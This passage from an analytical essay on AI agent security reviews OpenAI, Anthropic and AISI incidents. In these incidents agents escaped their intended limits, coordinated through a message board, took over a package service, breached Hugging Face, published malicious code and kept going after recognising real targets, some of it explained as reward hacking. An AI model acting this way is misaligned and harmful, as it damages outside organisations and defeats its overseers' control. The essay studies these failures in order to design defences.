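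Four of the six runs reached the same company, where the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the activity.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software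 project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents didn't break out of AISI's sandboxes. AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

The next table applies the three conditions to these cases.

| Case | Untrusted input | Unwatched run | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
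| OpenAI | OpenAI meant to restrict it, but agents read web pages and one another's messages | Yes, though staff looked into some alerts | Yes, the package service |
| Anthropic | Anthropic meant to confine it to the simulation, but the internet was open | Yes, Anthropic found the incidents in a later review | None reported between runs |
| AISI | Yes, by design | Yes, with only general security monitoring | Not planned, but later agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left on a public site |

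The scheme works here only if the operator applies it to what the agents could actually reach. OpenAI's evaluation was planned as an unattended run on shared infrastructure, which meets two of the conditions. It also met the third, reading untrusted input, once the agents could read one another's messages. AISI's case shows that a public website can serve as shared infrastructure even when an operator properly separates its own machines.

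None of these cases shows how often an ordinary agent would behave like this. All the agents had been told to break into something, and the testers had switched off safeguards that normally protect the public versions. Many tasks were also faulty. In OpenAI's tests, no model solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, although other agents overstepped even with correct instructions. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with its normal product harness and system prompt, preliminary results showed that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

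Anthropic found problems in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in about one in 12, but these rates are hard to compare. AISI allowed internet access in every run, and some of its agents continued from what earlier ones had left, so the ten runs in which it found problems are not independent cases.

### Trust in the agent itself

In all of these cases, the operators were honest and no outsider planted an instruction, yet the agents acted against what their operators wanted. The three conditions don't cover the assumption that failed here, that an agent will try to do its task as its operator intends. An invoice agent that renews a subscription unasked at least stays within its permissions, while OpenAI's agents worked around the limits placed on them.

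*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. OpenAI describes it as reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) and says that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In all these accounts, the agents were pursuing their assigned task.

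Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing infrastructure they weren't meant to touch, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. An operator couldn't have discovered this training history by examining the deployment.

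Anthropic argues that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend), because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. That defence is fair for a model that believed what it was told, but weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

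An operator can check whether her agent reads email, but not how it will behave on a task it can't solve. If trust in the agent were added as a fourth condition, giving 16 combinations, she couldn't fill in that column. Podala Narasimha puts harm without an adversary, which he calls "benign failure", in the same threat model as deliberate attacks, so that the same outside controls apply to both.

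The assumption is more useful for testing each protection in the table of combinations. The owner can ask whether the protection would still work if the agent itself were trying to get around it. Labelling outside text would not help, because no outside text caused the behaviour, but a mail server's limit of 50 messages a night would still apply.

### What determined how far the harm went

The three conditions explain much of how far the harm went, though not why the agents began to misbehave. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions flaws in shared infrastructure alongside the models' misaligned actions.

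Agents had time to escalate. OpenAI found that those given more room to reason were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. It also had several chances to intervene, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
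- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

People looked at some of this activity, so having someone present wouldn't have been enough. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it was false. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate once it knew what to look for.

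The shared service let every agent use what any one of them discovered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. On 19 July, agents running a different model also found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. Anthropic reported no such channel between its runs, and its incidents were few and separate, though they harmed other organisations. Its models and tasks were different, so the contrast only suggests that the shared service mattered.

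In AISI's case, good practice by outsiders limited the damage. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI terminated all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

### Uniform protection or protection matched to the conditions

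One way to design protection is to assume that every trust assumption fails in every deployment. Podala Narasimha's threat model comes close to this by assuming that the attacker controls the agent. The same controls then cover an agent compromised by prompt injection, one that makes mistakes and one that tries to cheat. Designers also avoid the risk of misclassifying a deployment, because they don't have to classify it first.

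The position is impossible if taken literally, because every design, including Podala Narasimha's, has a trusted computing base. In OpenAI's evaluation, that base included the package service in practice, whether or not anyone had listed it.

Adding more layers helps only if they fail independently. If two controls each miss 1% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same attempt only 0.01% of the time. If both depend on the same package service, the agent may need to defeat only that service, and the combined miss rate can return to nearly 1%. OpenAI similarly recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. A likely mistake with uniform protection is counting layers without checking what they have in common.

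These protections are most burdensome for the deployments with the least risk. The owner of the laptop version would have to maintain sandboxes, a gateway and an outside log for an agent that reads two files she typed herself. Agents with strict designs also complete fewer tasks, as the tests of CaMeL showed. People who find a protection pointless for harmless work tend to switch it off, and it may still be off when they give the agent riskier work.

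Matching protection to the conditions avoids most of this expense, but it depends on the classification being right. Suppose full protection would cost an extra *C* a year for a deployment that looks safe. There is a probability *m* that the classification is wrong, and each error brings an expected loss *L* that full protection would have prevented. Matching is cheaper only if

*mL* < *C*

If *C* is £2,000 and *L* is £100,000, matching saves money only if fewer than one classification in 50 is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both misjudged what their agents could reach. AISI knew that the internet was open, but admits that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate *m*. But they show that specialists make such errors, and a small firm would probably make more.

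The loss *L* should include harm to others. Hugging Face suffered the breach although it had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. An operator who counts only her own losses will choose too little protection, and uniform rules partly correct for that.

The stronger case is for a fixed minimum of protection in every deployment, with more added for each condition present. OpenAI's new plan follows this approach, with a higher baseline for all its research systems and extra safeguards for high-risk work. Podala Narasimha's own framework also varies how much an agent may do alone according to the environment and the risk of the action. Neither OpenAI nor Podala Narasimha has yet published results showing how well this works.

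For the invoice agent, the minimum protections could be an operating-system account without the owner's saved logins, credentials with narrow permissions, a spending limit enforced by the bank, and a stop control outside the agent. All of these are practical on the laptop. The owner would add the other protections as she adds email, overnight work and the shared server. If she were unsure whether a condition applied, she would assume it did.

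She should also test the classification, and repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the tasks change. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before its evaluations would have helped reveal the open connection sooner. On the rented server, with the host's permission, she could have a technician log in to the agent's account and try to open an outside web page, another firm's files and the settings that restrict the agent. If any attempt succeeds when it should have failed under the plan, she should correct the classification before the agent runs again.
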